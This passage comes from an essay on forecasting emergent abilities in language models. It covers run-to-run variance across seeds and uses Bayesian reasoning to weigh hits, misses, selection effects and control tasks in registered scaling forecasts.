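Zhao and colleagues found that training runs split into successes and failures in grammar as well as in long addition. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. A model that follows the structural rule scores 100% on the test sentences, and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%. With six layers, most seeds scored 100% and some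 scored 0%. With three layers, scores clustered around 70% and few reached 100%.

A single number is a poor forecast for such an ability. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of learning the skill and scoring 90%, and otherwise scores 0. The average score is 54%, which no run will get. A forecast of 54% minimises the expected squared error, but its typical error is 44 points and it is certain to miss by more than 5. A forecast of 90% comes within 5 points 60% of the time. An accurate forecast gives the probability of learning the skill and the score of a successful run, and Zhao and colleagues say researchers need to predict both.

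This also explains how a gradual change can look like a jump. If runs score 90% when they succeed and 0% when they fail, then raising the chance of success from 40% to 60% raises the average score from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A chart with one run per model size will often show a jump like this.

One run is also weak evidence about a probability. If one forecaster gives a 60% chance of success and another gives 90%, a success favours the second by only 1.5 to 1, and a failure favours the first by 4 to 1. Researchers can train small models many times, but a developer usually trains its largest model once. A correct probability may still give useful warning. In the addition experiments, the first successes appeared at sizes well below the size at which most seeds succeeded. If each run has a 5% chance of success, 50 runs have a 92% chance of including at least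 one success.

Forecasting training loss more accurately may not remove the uncertainty about a single run. In the MMLU experiment with 80 partly reset copies of a small model, the distribution of training loss across copies had one smooth peak, although the distribution of loss on MMLU answers did not. But a larger model reliably relearned the answer format, so the experiment doesn't show how much the seed matters in a full training run of a frontier model.

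### How much a hit is worth

According to the second step of the argument, the method *predicted* the rise. A match between the forecast and the result doesn't prove this, because a worthless method will sometimes be right by luck.

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a method tracks the real curve. If it does, its forecast has a 0.8 probability of landing within 5 points of the score. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.1, which is about right for a guess when every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, because an interval of 5 points either way covers a tenth of the scale. After a hit, Bayes' rule gives

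P(tracks the curve) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77

Now suppose that a forecast counts as a hit if it lands within 25 points. That interval can cover half of the scale, so a worthless method succeeds with probability 0.5, while a good one succeeds with probability 0.98. A hit raises the probability that the method is good from 0.3 to only 0.46. A miss is much more informative because the criterion is so easy to meet, and would lower the probability to 0.02. With a 5-point margin, a miss would lower it to 0.09.

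The calculation changes if many people make forecasts and readers hear only about the best one. If twenty worthless methods each have a 10% chance of a hit and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that one of the twenty methods tracks the curve and the rest are worthless, and a 0.7 probability that all twenty are worthless. Learning that at least one method hit raises the first probability to just 0.32. If the methods use the same small models and similar formulas, they tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one lucky hit is below 88%. If all twenty give the same forecast, that chance is 10%.

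The remedy is to freeze the successful methods and test them again. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty worthless methods succeeds twice in a row is 18%, and the chance that at least one succeeds three times in a row is 2%.

Repeated successful predictions are often less independent than they look. Howe's ten successful predictions on a wider network all relied on the same 975-step gap between the warning sign and the ability. He later concluded that this rule had kept working because the new settings happened not to change the time scale of learning. The ten runs are good evidence that the rule works at that setting, but they are little better than a single run as evidence that the gap carries over to new settings.

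### What a miss is worth

One failed forecast is weak evidence that an ability is unpredictable, because the method may simply have been bad. Suppose there is an even chance that some method could predict the ability, and that if so, a given attempt has a 30% chance of using a method that works. The hit rates are the same as before, 0.8 for a working method and 0.1 for a worthless one. One miss lowers the probability that the ability is predictable from 0.50 to 0.43, while one hit raises it to 0.76. A hit changes the probability more because a single working method is enough to show that an ability is predictable, while an ability is unpredictable only if every method fails. Ten misses would lower the probability to about 0.07, but only if they came from independent attempts rather than ten versions of the same S-curve.

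A forecast can fail because of the method used to make it. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size and keeping the best. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Someone who had stopped at 16 could have wrongly concluded that small models don't predict larger ones.

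This excuse must have limits, or no failure would ever count against predictability. After a successful forecast, defenders of emergence can just as conveniently say that the ability was never truly emergent. Both sides can avoid such excuses by agreeing beforehand on the tasks, the methods and the size of error that counts as a miss.

Tests of these forecasts should also include controls. If a forecaster correctly predicts the loss and the scores on steadily improving tasks, but misses on the flat tasks at the same extrapolation distance, bad small models are unlikely to explain the misses. Some of the flat tasks should be ones the forecaster expects to stay flat, because a forecaster who predicts a jump everywhere will catch every jump. The choice of controls also matters. Howe's simplest rule raised no false alarms in blocked networks trained on his simpler languages, and failed only on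 the language he had designed to make it fail.

| Results of a set of registered forecasts | What they would support |
|---|---|
| Hits from near-chance models, both on tasks that jump and on tasks that stay flat | The start of the rise is predictable at that distance |
| Hits on tasks that are already improving, with no forecasts from near chance | Growth is predictable, and the start of the rise remains untested |
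| Hits on the controls, but misses by several different methods on tasks that jump | The jumps are unpredictable at that distance with current methods |
| Misses on the controls as well | The methods or the small models are poor |
| Correct success rates across many seeds, but misses on single runs | The probability is predictable, and the individual outcome is not |

Many successful forecasts, including OpenAI's for GPT-4's coding, concern abilities that were already improving. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds accurate forecasts for a whole generation of models. It fits an S-curve in log compute to the score that a chosen share of models should stay below. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of the next generation of open models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the chosen share. For example, a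 curve meant to lie above 95% of models lay above 93 to 97% of the new ones. This is good evidence about the range of scores to expect at a given level of compute, but it doesn't predict when a particular model will rise above chance.

A convincing test of the start of the rise would need several unrelated tasks. With ten independent tasks that jump and a margin of 5 points, a worthless method would get four or more hits only about 1% of the time, and a method that tracks the curve would get fewer than four hits less than 0.1% of the time. Four or five hits would fit neither kind of method well. Most likely, the method would work for some kinds of task and not others, and the forecaster could register a guess about which ones before the next model.
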